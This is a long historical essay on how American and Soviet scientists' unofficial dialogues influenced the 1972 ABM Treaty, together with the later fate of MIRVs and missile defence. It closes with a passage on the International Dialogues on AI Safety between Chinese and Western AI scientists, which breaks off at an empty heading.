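Adler and Cameron agree that a dialogue with foreign scientists can lead to a treaty only if the government at home is prepared to propose the idea. After the Udaipur proposal, that took about three years. The government does not have to believe the scientists' reasons. McNamara supported limits because he thought missile defences would make both countries less safe, while Laird supported them because he expected to lose in Congress. Either motive could lead to an American offer, although Laird's lasted only until Congress seemed likely to change its mind.

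Scientists can therefore help at home either by persuading policymakers, as they seem to have done with McNamara, or by making policies they oppose harder to fund, as they helped to do in the Senate. If Johnson had approved the Chiefs' 25-city system in January 1967, the Americans in the study group would have been urging Soviet restraint while their own government built the largest missile defence in the world. Millionshchikov would then have had very little to take to his leaders, whatever he privately thought of the argument.

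## How the argument reached the Soviet leadership, and whether it decided the treaty

In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told British ministers that the American attitude to missile defence was "obscurantism and misanthropy". Five years later his government signed a treaty that allowed hardly any missile defence. American scientists had been making the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues since 1964 and had won some of them over. It is much harder to show that those colleagues changed their leaders' minds.

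### Kosygin in London and at Glassboro

Kosygin understood the argument but rejected it. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes on the British record of Kosygin's talks with Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown. Brown asked for a mutual halt to missile defences before things went too far. Kosygin replied that he fully understood the view that defences on one side stimulate new offensive weapons on the other, but the comparison of costs appalled him. He took President Johnson and McNamara to be saying that offensive weapons were the better buy, and objected to a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said mankind could live in peace if all countries could perfect their defences.

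He was less committed to building them than this suggests. He told the British that his government had not made a final decision, that missile defences were very costly and that he did not want to develop them. But he expected both sides to spend the money on offensive missiles if they gave up missile defences. At a press conference in London he defended missile defence as a way of saving lives. Six days later *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, presented his remarks as an offer to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Most earlier signs had suggested otherwise. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967), dated 8 February, found that Soviet officials had consistently given the impression, in public and private, that their government was committed to deployment.

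In June Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch McNamara explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021). Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official summary of the talks, records that Kosygin would not discuss limits on defences without also discussing offensive weapons. McNamara and Johnson assured him that they meant to limit both. That afternoon Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defences. Two days later Johnson repeatedly asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin offered to bring a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but saw no real prospects while the Vietnam War continued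 and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Kosygin therefore had a moral objection, that defences save lives, and a bargaining objection, that a ban on defences alone would leave American missiles untouched. An agreement on both defences and offensive missiles would meet the bargaining objection, and his government had already asked for one. In March, the American ambassador to NATO told the allies that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had told Washington on 18 January that Moscow would listen to proposals if they covered offensive systems too (Cleveland, 1967, *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*).

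### What the two governments signed

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow, along with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, largely because neither country had developed a second, according to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

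Two hundred interceptors could not protect a country from the other superpower. At the study group's meeting in Moscow in December 1967, Doty had said that the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers. If each carried one warhead and every interceptor hit its target, 200 interceptors would have stopped fewer than one in ten of the warheads.

By signing the treaty, the Soviet leaders accepted that nearly all their cities would remain vulnerable to retaliation. This reversed the position Kosygin had defended in London. At Glassboro he had also denied that missile defences were the root cause of the trouble between the two countries. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* describes the treaty as a way to eliminate a powerful driver of the nuclear arms race, which is what the American scientists had said.

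But the Soviet Union did not give up much. It was already building a missile defence around Moscow, and the treaty let it keep one there. It had asked in 1967 for an agreement on both offensive and defensive weapons, and in 1972 it got agreements on both. Its leaders did have to abandon the hope of defending the rest of the country. How large a sacrifice that was depends on how seriously they still took that hope.

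### Ways to reach the leaders

A small group of men, including Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of a commission on arms control, decided the Soviet position. The scientists who attended Pugwash had personal and institutional connections to them. Millionshchikov, for example, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences.

The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, was closer still to the leadership, which greatly respected him. He would have discussed arms control with the Pugwash scientists, and he was due to give the study group lunch on the last day of its December 1967 meeting. At a key meeting on offensive forces, Keldysh argued that the Soviet Union should concentrate on deterring an attack. This is the clearest known case of a senior scientist putting part of the American view to the people who made the decisions. But the meeting was not about missile defence, and Keldysh may have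 reached his opinion independently of Pugwash. Soviet strategy was moving from plans to strike first in a crisis towards deterrence during the 1960s anyway, and much of the pressure for that change came from the military.

The officials and security agents who watched the scientists could also pass on what they heard. Evangelista argues that a KGB agent in the Soviet Pugwash delegation could have reported directly to the top leadership. Such reports might have brought an argument to the leaders' attention without recommending it. An officer at the December 1967 meeting would have heard the Americans explain how defences drive the arms race, and then two Soviet engineers reject the explanation. He might have reported both sides, or only the one he found convincing.

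Soviet leaders also took notice when two members of their own delegation disagreed at a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading scientist arguing for limits on missile defence and a military official arguing against them. In the 1950s Soviet delegates had arrived with written instructions and defended a common line, so an open disagreement was a sign that the government's experts were divided. It gave the leaders a reason to ask what the dispute was about.

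At the December meeting, participants spoke openly about carrying messages. Wiesner suggested that if the group thought talks on offensive and defensive weapons were urgent, its members could tell their governments so. Doty wanted to know what would be possible once the Vietnam War was over, and said the Soviet answer would be the most useful message the Americans could take home. Artsimovich, discussing the planned treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the scientists should tell both governments to move ahead with it.

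One of the Americans at the December 1967 meeting was Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences record, he explained Johnson's Vietnam policy at length and heard privately over lunch that Moscow would be flexible about the non-proliferation treaty. Kissinger, who later helped shape the American position, had therefore heard Soviet scientists discuss missile defence before SALT began. One of those scientists, Shchukin, later served in the Soviet delegation to SALT, although at the meeting he still supported missile defence.

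The scientists may also have been following their leaders. Millionshchikov put "keeping them thin" on the agenda in December 1967, eleven months after Dobrynin told Washington that his government would discuss limits on both kinds of weapon. By then, Soviet scientists could support such limits without departing from official policy. Millionshchikov had earlier told Gell-Mann at Dubna that the American idea was "not so crazy". That remark is better evidence that the scientists moved first, but it depends on one man's memory.

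### How little evidence of advice survives

There is almost no record of what advice the Soviet leaders received about missile defence, and very little evidence that scientists appealed to them directly. Evangelista worked in the Soviet archives but found less there than one might hope, according to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the notes of a conversation with him (Spencer, 1994).

Some confident statements about the scientists' influence have thin support. Von Hippel writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government, but cites only a single page note in a 1984 book on missile defence. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, says that Soviet scientists persuaded the political leadership to downplay work on missile defences during the 1970s and 1980s. Velikhov succeeded Artsimovich in the fusion programme and Millionshchikov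 at the Academy, so he was well placed to know. But he was describing his own circle's success, and much of that period came after the treaty.

The letter that Velikhov's committee sent to American scientists in 1983 made a more modest claim. It credited American physicists with persuading leading Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*. That supports the claim that Americans persuaded Soviet scientists, but not that those scientists persuaded Brezhnev.

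Soviet decision-making was so secret that the lack of a record is a poor reason to dismiss the scientists' influence, though it can't establish that influence either. Suppose a historian begins with even odds that scientists urged Brezhnev or Kosygin in person to accept limits, and thinks such advice would have left a record one time in ten. Finding no record should lower the probability only from 50% to about 47%.

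Historians have better evidence about the 1980s than about the ABM Treaty. Velikhov had a personal relationship with Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. His committee published a book in 1986 explaining how cheap countermeasures could neutralise American defences in space, and Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would use such countermeasures instead of building a matching system. Von Hippel, who worked with the committee, thinks it helped persuade Gorbachev. We therefore know what Velikhov recommended and that Gorbachev did it, whereas for the ABM Treaty we know who could have advised the leaders and what they decided, but not what advice they received.

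### Testing the explanations

At least six factors could have led the Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defence. Several may have combined, but each would leave different evidence.

If scientists persuaded the leaders, private Soviet papers should show the leaders using the scientists' reasons among themselves and accepting limits while they still thought missile defence might work. Historians have not found such papers, but they know that the Soviet government came to use the strategic argument in public and in private exchanges with the Americans. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, thinks this makes it likely that people who believed the argument had explained it to the leaders. But Soviet officials may have adopted American language because it was the easiest way to show they were ready to negotiate. Kosygin's remarks in London also show that a leader could understand the argument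 and still reject it.

Kubbig (1998) makes a stronger claim in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*. Using sources that scholars had not systematically evaluated before, he concludes that the Americans in Pugwash and the study group brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". The change was certainly large if we start from Kosygin's moral objection to giving up defences, but it looks smaller if we start from Dobrynin's offer in January 1967 to discuss both kinds of weapon.

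Evangelista argues partly by elimination. He examines the other reasons Soviet leaders had for limiting missile defence and finds none decisive, which leaves the scientists' argument. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, calls the case for the influence of such groups powerful, and thinks leaders listened to them because they were credible. The weakness of arguing by elimination is that several of the other reasons together might have been enough, even if none was decisive alone.

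Technical disappointment is a more serious rival explanation. If the leaders gave up missile defence because they thought it would not work, we should find setbacks in the Soviet programme and pessimistic reports from its engineers before the government changed its position. Cleveland told the allies in March 1967 that the uneven pace of Soviet work suggested a false start, technical difficulties and a return to research, but that the Soviets did not seem discouraged. By 1972 projects had failed and internal assessments had found the technology unviable. Historians cannot tell whether the leaders had lost all hope of making the technology work by the time they settled their negotiating position.

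Even if this explanation is right, the scientists may still have had some influence. The Americans had always argued that missile defences were futile as well as dangerous, and Soviet scientists could have passed on the argument that they were futile. A leader who heard from Keldysh or Millionshchikov that decoys would defeat any interceptor would have had a good reason to sign, whatever he thought about strategic stability. But Soviet engineers could have told him the same thing from their own tests.

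If cost mattered to the Soviet leaders, we would expect them to complain about the budget, and there are plenty of such complaints. Besides what he said in London, Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that he had to hurry home to present a three-year budget and was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful purposes. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him explaining how hard it was to turn people down. Cleveland estimated that a full Soviet system would cost at least $20 billion.

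But cost had not stopped the government from starting work around Moscow. Cost also explains restraint better than it explains a treaty. A country that can't afford a weapon can decide not to build it without an agreement. It needs an agreement only if it also wants something from its rival or wants to protect its decision from generals and officials who would like to reopen it.

Soviet leaders may have wanted the agreement itself most of all. If so, we would expect them to have been ready to sign without being fully convinced about missile defence, and to have valued the treaty for what it showed about relations between the two countries. The evidence fits this well. Evangelista himself accepts that Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms control success. After the signing, Soviet newspapers praised the treaty's equality, which Soviet officials stressed above all else. In 1967 Kosygin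 had treated the Vietnam War as an obstacle to talks, but the war was still going on when Brezhnev signed.

Other countries gave both governments another reason to agree. At the December 1967 meeting Wiesner said that India and others wanted the big nuclear powers to accept restraints of their own, and Kissinger doubted that a non-proliferation treaty could last without them. Article VI of that treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits its members to negotiate on ending the arms race. Nazarkin (2021) describes the 1972 agreements as a valuable contribution to carrying out that commitment. But any reasonable agreement would have served this purpose. Soviet leaders seem unlikely to have given up a defence they believed in merely to improve relations with Washington.

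Soviet leaders also heard the case against missile defence from American officials. Johnson wrote to Kosygin on 21 January 1967, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the Soviet reply, which agreed to continue the exchange of views, to 27 February. McNamara made his case at Glassboro, and American negotiators could repeat it during the two and a half years of SALT. If the officials persuaded the Soviet leaders, the Soviet position should have shifted after official meetings and towards the officials' version of the argument.

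At first their efforts seem to have backfired. Kosygin remembered little except McNamara's comparison of costs. Three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced an American missile defence. Cleveland had told NATO in March that the argument about a new round in the arms race did not seem to have "struck home" with Soviet leaders. Soviet officials and scholars had been hearing that argument through Pugwash for years, and had published rebuttals. A government has reason to distrust a rival's officials who advise it not to defend itself, but Soviet scientists could recommend the same policy without raising that suspicion.

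The officials' version of the argument differed from the scientists'. Cleveland told the allies that missile defences on both sides would be expensive and raise tension, but would not tempt either side to strike first. Washington had therefore dropped half of the scientists' case, the part about what frightened leaders might do in a crisis. A Soviet document that discussed this danger would point to the scientists' influence, while one that mentioned only cost and numbers would be equally consistent with influence from either group. Finding either kind of document in the private papers of Brezhnev or Kosygin would help a great deal in tracing how the argument reached the Soviet leadership.

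Finally, the Soviet leaders may have feared the American system. If so, they should have become more interested in limits as the United States came closer to building it, and should have wanted to restrict it while keeping their own. The timing fits this, since SALT opened three months after the Senate approved Safeguard by one vote. At the December 1967 meeting, Shchukin had asked the Americans whether their light system would stay limited. The treaty held the United States to two sites and left the defence around Moscow in place.

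Fear can explain why the Soviet leaders responded, but they could have responded by building more missiles and interceptors instead of negotiating. Dawn reported in September 1967 that the British Foreign Office was worried about "dangerous repercussions" from the American decision to build a missile defence. Observers in London thought Brezhnev and the military commanders might now press for more weapons, against Kosygin's preference for consumer goods.

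Soviet leaders could also fear American interceptors because of the advantage they would give the United States. A leader can want to stop a rival's defences without accepting that his own would endanger his country. Soviet leaders may therefore have signed a treaty based on mutual risk because they expected to lose a race to build defences.

### Two readings of the decision

These explanations fit together in two main ways. In one reading, the leaders' technical advisers had all become pessimistic about missile defence before SALT reached its decisive stage. The leaders wanted an agreement, and limiting missile defence meant giving up something they did not expect to have, so they would have signed even if nobody had explained strategic stability to them.

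Evangelista supports the other reading, in which some influential people in Moscow still expected missile defence to improve, and the leaders would not have given up that prospect just to get an agreement. They also had to believe that building defences would make the Soviet Union less safe, and Soviet scientists helped convince them.

The two readings are about equally likely on the surviving evidence. They disagree about how optimistic Soviet leaders still were about missile defence around 1970, and the records are unclear on this. An internal Soviet paper from those years forecasting an effective national system would strongly support Evangelista's reading.

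It would therefore be an exaggeration to call the treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy without saying how uncertain that is. As an invented example, suppose that in the first reading the chance of a treaty was 90% with or without the scientists. In Evangelista's reading, suppose it was 40% without them and 80% with them. If each reading is equally likely, the scientists raised the chance of a treaty by 20 percentage points on average. That would be a large effect for a few dozen meetings, but it would not mean that there would have been no treaty without the scientists.

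The 40% reflects the possibility that Soviet negotiators would have accepted an American proposal during bargaining even if their leaders had never been persuaded by the scientists' argument. The treaty also depended on work that Pugwash had no part in, including the official negotiations and a private channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin.

### A window of opportunity

In both readings, the scientists were urging leaders to do something they already had several reasons to do. Political scientists call a period when a government is unusually open to a particular policy change a window of opportunity. The window was nearly shut in June 1967, when Kosygin would not set a date for talks and the United States had not yet decided to build a missile defence. Soviet scientists had little to do with most of the changes that followed. By 1970 there was an American system to bargain over, Soviet leaders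 wanted an agreement, and a Soviet national defence looked less promising.

A group with modest influence is most likely to change a decision when leaders are already close to making it. Suppose leaders sign a treaty once their reasons add up to 100 points, and scientists can contribute 15. If the leaders start with 50 points, the scientists will fail however good their argument is. If the leaders start with 110, they will sign without them. The scientists change the outcome only if the leaders start with at least 85 points but fewer than 100.

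In that narrow range, scientists may only need to assure a premier that his country is not giving up a workable defence, or give him an answer to a general who says it is, without converting anyone to a whole theory of nuclear strategy. Evangelista told Spencer that outsiders had difficulty reaching Soviet leaders before 1989, but that the leaders carried out their ideas if they caught on. Kosygin and Brezhnev had rivals and generals to deal with, but no Senate that could divide 50–50 over the budget, whereas McNamara had to worry about Congress even when he had convinced himself.

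Scientists also have to develop an argument before leaders want it. Von Hippel compares independent scientists to scouts who map technical territory, which government experts can then secure quickly once they are allowed to move. Governments often avoid exploring new ideas for fear of losing political room to manoeuvre. Millionshchikov first heard the case against missile defence almost six years before SALT began. If the Americans had waited until 1969 to raise it, he might still have been calling the argument crazy when his government needed advice.

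The scientists may also have influenced what kind of agreement the leaders reached, since a wish for better relations with Washington does not settle how many interceptors each side may have. A paper that Wiesner circulated for the December 1967 meeting set out four possibilities: let the arms race continue, ban defences and freeze offensive weapons, ban defences and reduce offensive weapons, or limit both at once. Khvostov preferred the last. The 1972 agreements came closer to the second, so the Soviet government eventually accepted stricter limits on defence than Khvostov had seemed to want. If the scientists' argument affected this outcome, it may have done so by making a very small number of interceptors seem safer than a moderate number. Soviet leaders could also have accepted the stricter limits because they doubted that interceptors would work.

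A group that concentrates on policies leaders already favour will often appear more influential than it is, because governments would have followed some of its recommendations anyway. Nobody knows how close Brezhnev and Kosygin were to a decision before the scientists spoke to them, so we cannot tell whether the two leaders would have made the same decision without them.

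## What the ABM Treaty left unchanged

While the ABM Treaty limited missile defences, both superpowers kept adding nuclear warheads. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimated that the Soviet Union had 2,550 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers at the end of 1972 and 8,716 ten years later. By a similar count, the American total rose from about 7,900 to about 10,500. Both counts assume that Soviet missiles carried as many warheads as they could. The Pentagon's published figures were lower, partly because it counted fewer bombs per bomber, but they also rose, from 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 to 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981.

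The number of Soviet land-based long-range missiles fell from 1,547 in 1972 to 1,398 in 1982, but the number of warheads on them rose from about 1,500 to almost 5,900. The new warheads were MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, which travel on one missile and then separate to hit different targets. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, as Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* pointed out.

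Opponents of missile defence had expected more restraint. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, some officials and outside experts argued in 1970 that strict limits on defences would free both sides from pressure to build more missiles to overcome them. A committee of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which Halperin chaired and which included York, Kistiakowsky and Rathjens, thought such limits would remove much of the need to test improved MIRV warheads.

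One purpose of American MIRVs had been to overwhelm Soviet defences with more warheads than they could stop. The treaty largely removed that purpose, yet the number of warheads on American submarines more than doubled between 1972 and 1978, from about 2,400 to 5,100. At the study group's 1967 meeting, Blagonravov had correctly predicted that engineers would keep improving missiles whether or not anyone built defences. The scientists had overestimated how much of the arms race was a reaction to defences, though warheads might have multiplied even faster if both countries had built national defences.

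### How multiple warheads escaped the talks

Many of the scientists who opposed missile defence also opposed MIRVs. On 2 June 1969 Rathjens and Ruina sent Kissinger a memorandum proposing a moratorium on tests of multiple warheads. Within the government, Gerard Smith, the head of ACDA, argued for a ban. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, quotes Smith's warning that if you leave some weapons out of an agreement, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". ACDA predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978.

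The ABM Treaty left in place the danger that scientists had seen in missile defence, that one side might gain by striking first. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who discussed the problem with Kissinger, explained it in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. A warhead that explodes close enough to a missile silo destroys it, so once warheads are accurate and powerful enough, the safety of the silos is "simply a matter of arithmetic".

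The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles. An attacker aiming two warheads at each would need 2,108 warheads. If each missile carried only one, that would take more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union had on land. With ten warheads per missile, 211 missiles would be enough, and the attacker could keep most of its force in reserve. MIRVs therefore met one condition of the earlier argument about first strikes, that one missile could destroy several. Missiles that carry many warheads are also the most valuable targets, so their owner has a reason to fire them early.

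American negotiators proposed a MIRV ban in 1970 but tied it to on-site inspections. In a passage quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, wrote that Nixon and Kissinger knew Moscow could not accept this condition. He recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something only the Americans had.

Kissinger later gave other reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding during the Vietnam War, and the administration doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. He also said that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. But an American who had worked with the negotiators told WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to stop testing, even though the United States had already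 tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. These recollections come from people with reputations to protect, but it seems clear that the White House did not try hard to find out whether Moscow would agree.

In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the implications of a "MIRVed world". Arms Control Wonk (2016) questions his honesty, arguing that everyone important in the decision knew what would follow. Smith's warning and his agency's forecast support that criticism. Nixon and Kissinger had expected American technology to stay ahead, but the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974. The best limit Kissinger could negotiate that year allowed each side 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads.

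### Why one proposal passed and the other failed

The American armed forces lost little by giving up missile defence, since Safeguard had barely survived in the Senate and even its main contractor expected little of it. MIRVs, by contrast, worked, had funding and were already entering service. The first Minuteman III missiles, which could carry three warheads each, went on alert in August 1970, while the talks were under way. MIRVs were also cheap, because they let the Air Force double or triple its warheads without digging new silos.

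A MIRV ban would have been harder for the Soviet armed forces to accept than limits on missile defence. The ABM Treaty let them keep their interceptors around Moscow, but a ban on MIRV tests would have left them without a weapon the Americans had already tested.

Limits on missile defence were also easier to verify. Satellites can photograph the large radars and launch sites that a missile defence system needs, which take years to build, but they cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. On-site inspectors could have counted them, but the Soviet government had refused to accept more than three inspections a year even for a nuclear test ban.

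A ban on flight tests would have partly solved this problem, because no country would rely on MIRVs without testing them, and a rival could track the tests from outside that country's territory. WGBH's interviewee called a test ban the "real handle" on verification. It would have worked best before the United States finished its tests, and each successful test reduced its value. Verification was therefore difficult, but what the armed forces stood to lose probably mattered more. If the White House had wanted a ban, it could have stopped American tests in 1969 while it negotiated.

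The freedom to build new weapons also helped the 1972 agreements win support. Secretary of Defense Laird had warned in July 1971 that Soviet missile programmes could end parity, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs also had deep reservations. Cameron writes that the administration pressed on with the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber partly to secure the Defense Department's approval. Only two senators voted against each agreement. A treaty that also banned MIRVs would probably have met much stronger opposition, so the scientists may have succeeded in limiting defences partly because they had failed to restrict new offensive weapons.

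### Whether Moscow accepted mutual vulnerability

In both 1972 and 1982, each superpower could still destroy the other after being attacked. But a government can tolerate that situation while trying to escape it. To accept mutual vulnerability as a principle, it would have to leave its rival's retaliatory forces alone even if it found a way to destroy them.

Soviet planners of the early 1960s hoped to strike first if war seemed unavoidable. Norris and Cochran's figures show that in 1965, 142 of the 220 missiles of the two main Soviet types stood at "soft" sites, with little protection from a nearby explosion. The Soviet Union had to fire these missiles early or risk losing them. It then put hundreds of new missiles into underground silos, which made it possible to wait. The historian David Holloway describes the resulting change in strategy as a move from planned pre-emption to assured retaliation.

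Scientists had a small part in this change. Keldysh had argued for concentrating on deterrence, but the new silos would have encouraged the same change even if Soviet and American scientists had never met. Assured retaliation is also the part of the argument that generals can accept more easily, because it means protecting their own missiles, while the other part requires them to want the enemy's missiles to survive.

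Americans argued throughout the 1970s about whether Soviet leaders had accepted even the easier half. In a paper that the US Senate printed early in the decade, a sceptic argued that Moscow treated SALT as a political contest in which one side's gain was the other's loss. In 1977 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes cited Soviet military writings about victory to argue that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who had served on the American SALT delegation, replied that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. Officers everywhere write about how to win a war if one comes, so such writings do not show that their governments expect to win it.

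The growth of the Soviet arsenal seemed to support Pipes. According to an official US Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. By 1982 the Soviet Union had 308 of its largest type, most of them with ten warheads each. However, the United States also had about 5,000 warheads on submarines, many of which would have been at sea.

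Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War favour Garthoff. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that American intelligence had greatly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The missiles could not have carried out a successful first strike, and Soviet planning had concentrated on retaliation. The documents are better evidence of what the missiles could do than of what Brezhnev hoped they would eventually do. The Soviet Union kept making its missiles more accurate, although it didn't need the extra accuracy to destroy cities. Soviet leaders seem to have wanted a secure deterrent of their own without accepting any duty to leave the American one secure.

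### The American search for an advantage

American leaders were no more consistent. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to seek a decisive advantage by making a first strike attractive or by building a defence against retaliation. Kieninger notes that in the same briefing Kissinger assured them that the United States would keep its lead in warheads and had a "significant advantage" in technological competition. That lead came from MIRVs, the weapon most likely to make a first strike attractive.

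The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that the United States, in this search for an advantage, spent heavily during the Cold War on finding and tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, the weapons the Soviet Union relied on most to survive an attack. Cameron, who draws on their work, reports that some policymakers thought the new weapons might limit the damage to the United States in a nuclear war, an aim McNamara had given up.

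Policymakers also valued a technological lead as a symbol. Nixon told the National Security Council that appearances mattered to allies and the public. A visible lead made the American promise to defend Western Europe easier to believe, which gave countries such as West Germany less reason to want their own nuclear weapons. In Cameron's view, the lead helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons even though it made the balance between the superpowers less stable.

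Symbolism can explain a visible new missile better than it can explain submarine tracking, because the Navy kept much of the tracking secret and a secret advantage can't reassure an ally. Green and Long's evidence therefore suggests that some American planners hoped to escape mutual vulnerability. They may not have been able to, since a few submarines that the Navy missed could have destroyed dozens of cities.

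Schelling was disappointed with the result, and wrote in a winter 1985 article that arms control had "gone off the tracks". In his view, negotiators had argued about numbers of weapons and neglected the features that made a first strike tempting, such as accuracy, speed and the number of warheads available for each target.

### The treaty after 1983

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to explore space-based weapons, such as lasers, that could destroy missiles. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences, so if the programme succeeded, the United States would have to change the treaty or leave it.

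By then the Soviet–American study group had a successor. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled in Peace Magazine that the US National Academy of Sciences had set up a committee in 1980 to meet Soviet scientists once or twice a year. Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, replied to the open letter from Velikhov's group that they still opposed missile defence. In November 1983 they flew to Moscow to discuss it.

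Von Hippel remembers that people on both sides wondered whether missile defence might now be possible. Garwin led the technical argument against it in the United States, while Velikhov and the physicist Roald Sagdeev made the case to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. They had an easier task than Ruina and Gell-Mann at Udaipur, because both governments had already signed a treaty based on the same argument. The scientists probably did more to keep the Soviet Union from building a matching system than to change Reagan's mind.

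They also helped with a dispute about Soviet cheating. The treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors across its interior. The Soviet Union was building one deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. In 1987 Velikhov arranged for American scientists and three members of Congress to fly there at a few hours' notice. The visitors concluded that the radar broke the treaty but, contrary to the US government's claim, was not meant for directing a missile defence. The Soviet government later agreed to dismantle it. The treaty survived this serious violation partly because scientists could show that the radar was less dangerous than it looked.

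The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, explains the decision in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank. North Korea tested a long-range missile in August 1998, and American officials also worried about Iraq and Iran. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence against a small attack or an accidental launch, but the talks with Russia failed. His successor, George W. Bush, chose to withdraw. With the Soviet Union gone, fewer Americans worried about how Moscow would respond.

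Russia did not respond with a rapid build-up. Relations were still fairly good, and Russia could not easily have afforded a new arms race. In 2002 the two countries agreed to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Edelman calls this the largest numerical cut of any nuclear arms treaty. In 2018 President Putin announced several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as an answer to the defences the United States had built since leaving the treaty. He may have wanted the weapons anyway, but Wiesner and York had predicted in 1964 that work on missile defence would lead to the invention of weapons to defeat it.

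## What AI scientists from China and the West have jointly told governments

The AI scientists who began meeting in October 2023 worried about a technology that companies were building to sell, whereas the American and Soviet scientists had argued about weapons that their governments built to threaten each other. By April 2026 the AI scientists had held five meetings, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and produced five joint statements. In all five, the signatories warned of dangers that China and Western countries share, but the danger they emphasised had changed by the fifth meeting.

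### The founders and the organiser

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Ya-Qin Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined at the second meeting.

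The first meeting almost certainly took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives that location, and CHAI was a partner in the event. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. The similar names probably caused the confusion.

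The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. The forum started in 2023 as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and later became independent (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Heide also helped write Guest and colleagues' guide to running such dialogues, which came out on 31 October 2023, the day CHAI published the first joint statement.

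Cyrus Eaton's money had embarrassed the Pugwash scientists, and money from AI companies would be just as awkward for a group that wants governments to regulate them. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to its website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Packard Foundation's page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants to the forum of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. But company staff have signed the statements. The head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, both Chinese companies, signed in Beijing, and a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed in Venice.

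The forum also keeps in touch with Chinese experts between dialogues. In March 2026 Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua. That month the forum helped run a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai, where nearly twenty people discussed regulation and possible international agreements, according to CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026).

### How the participants produce a statement

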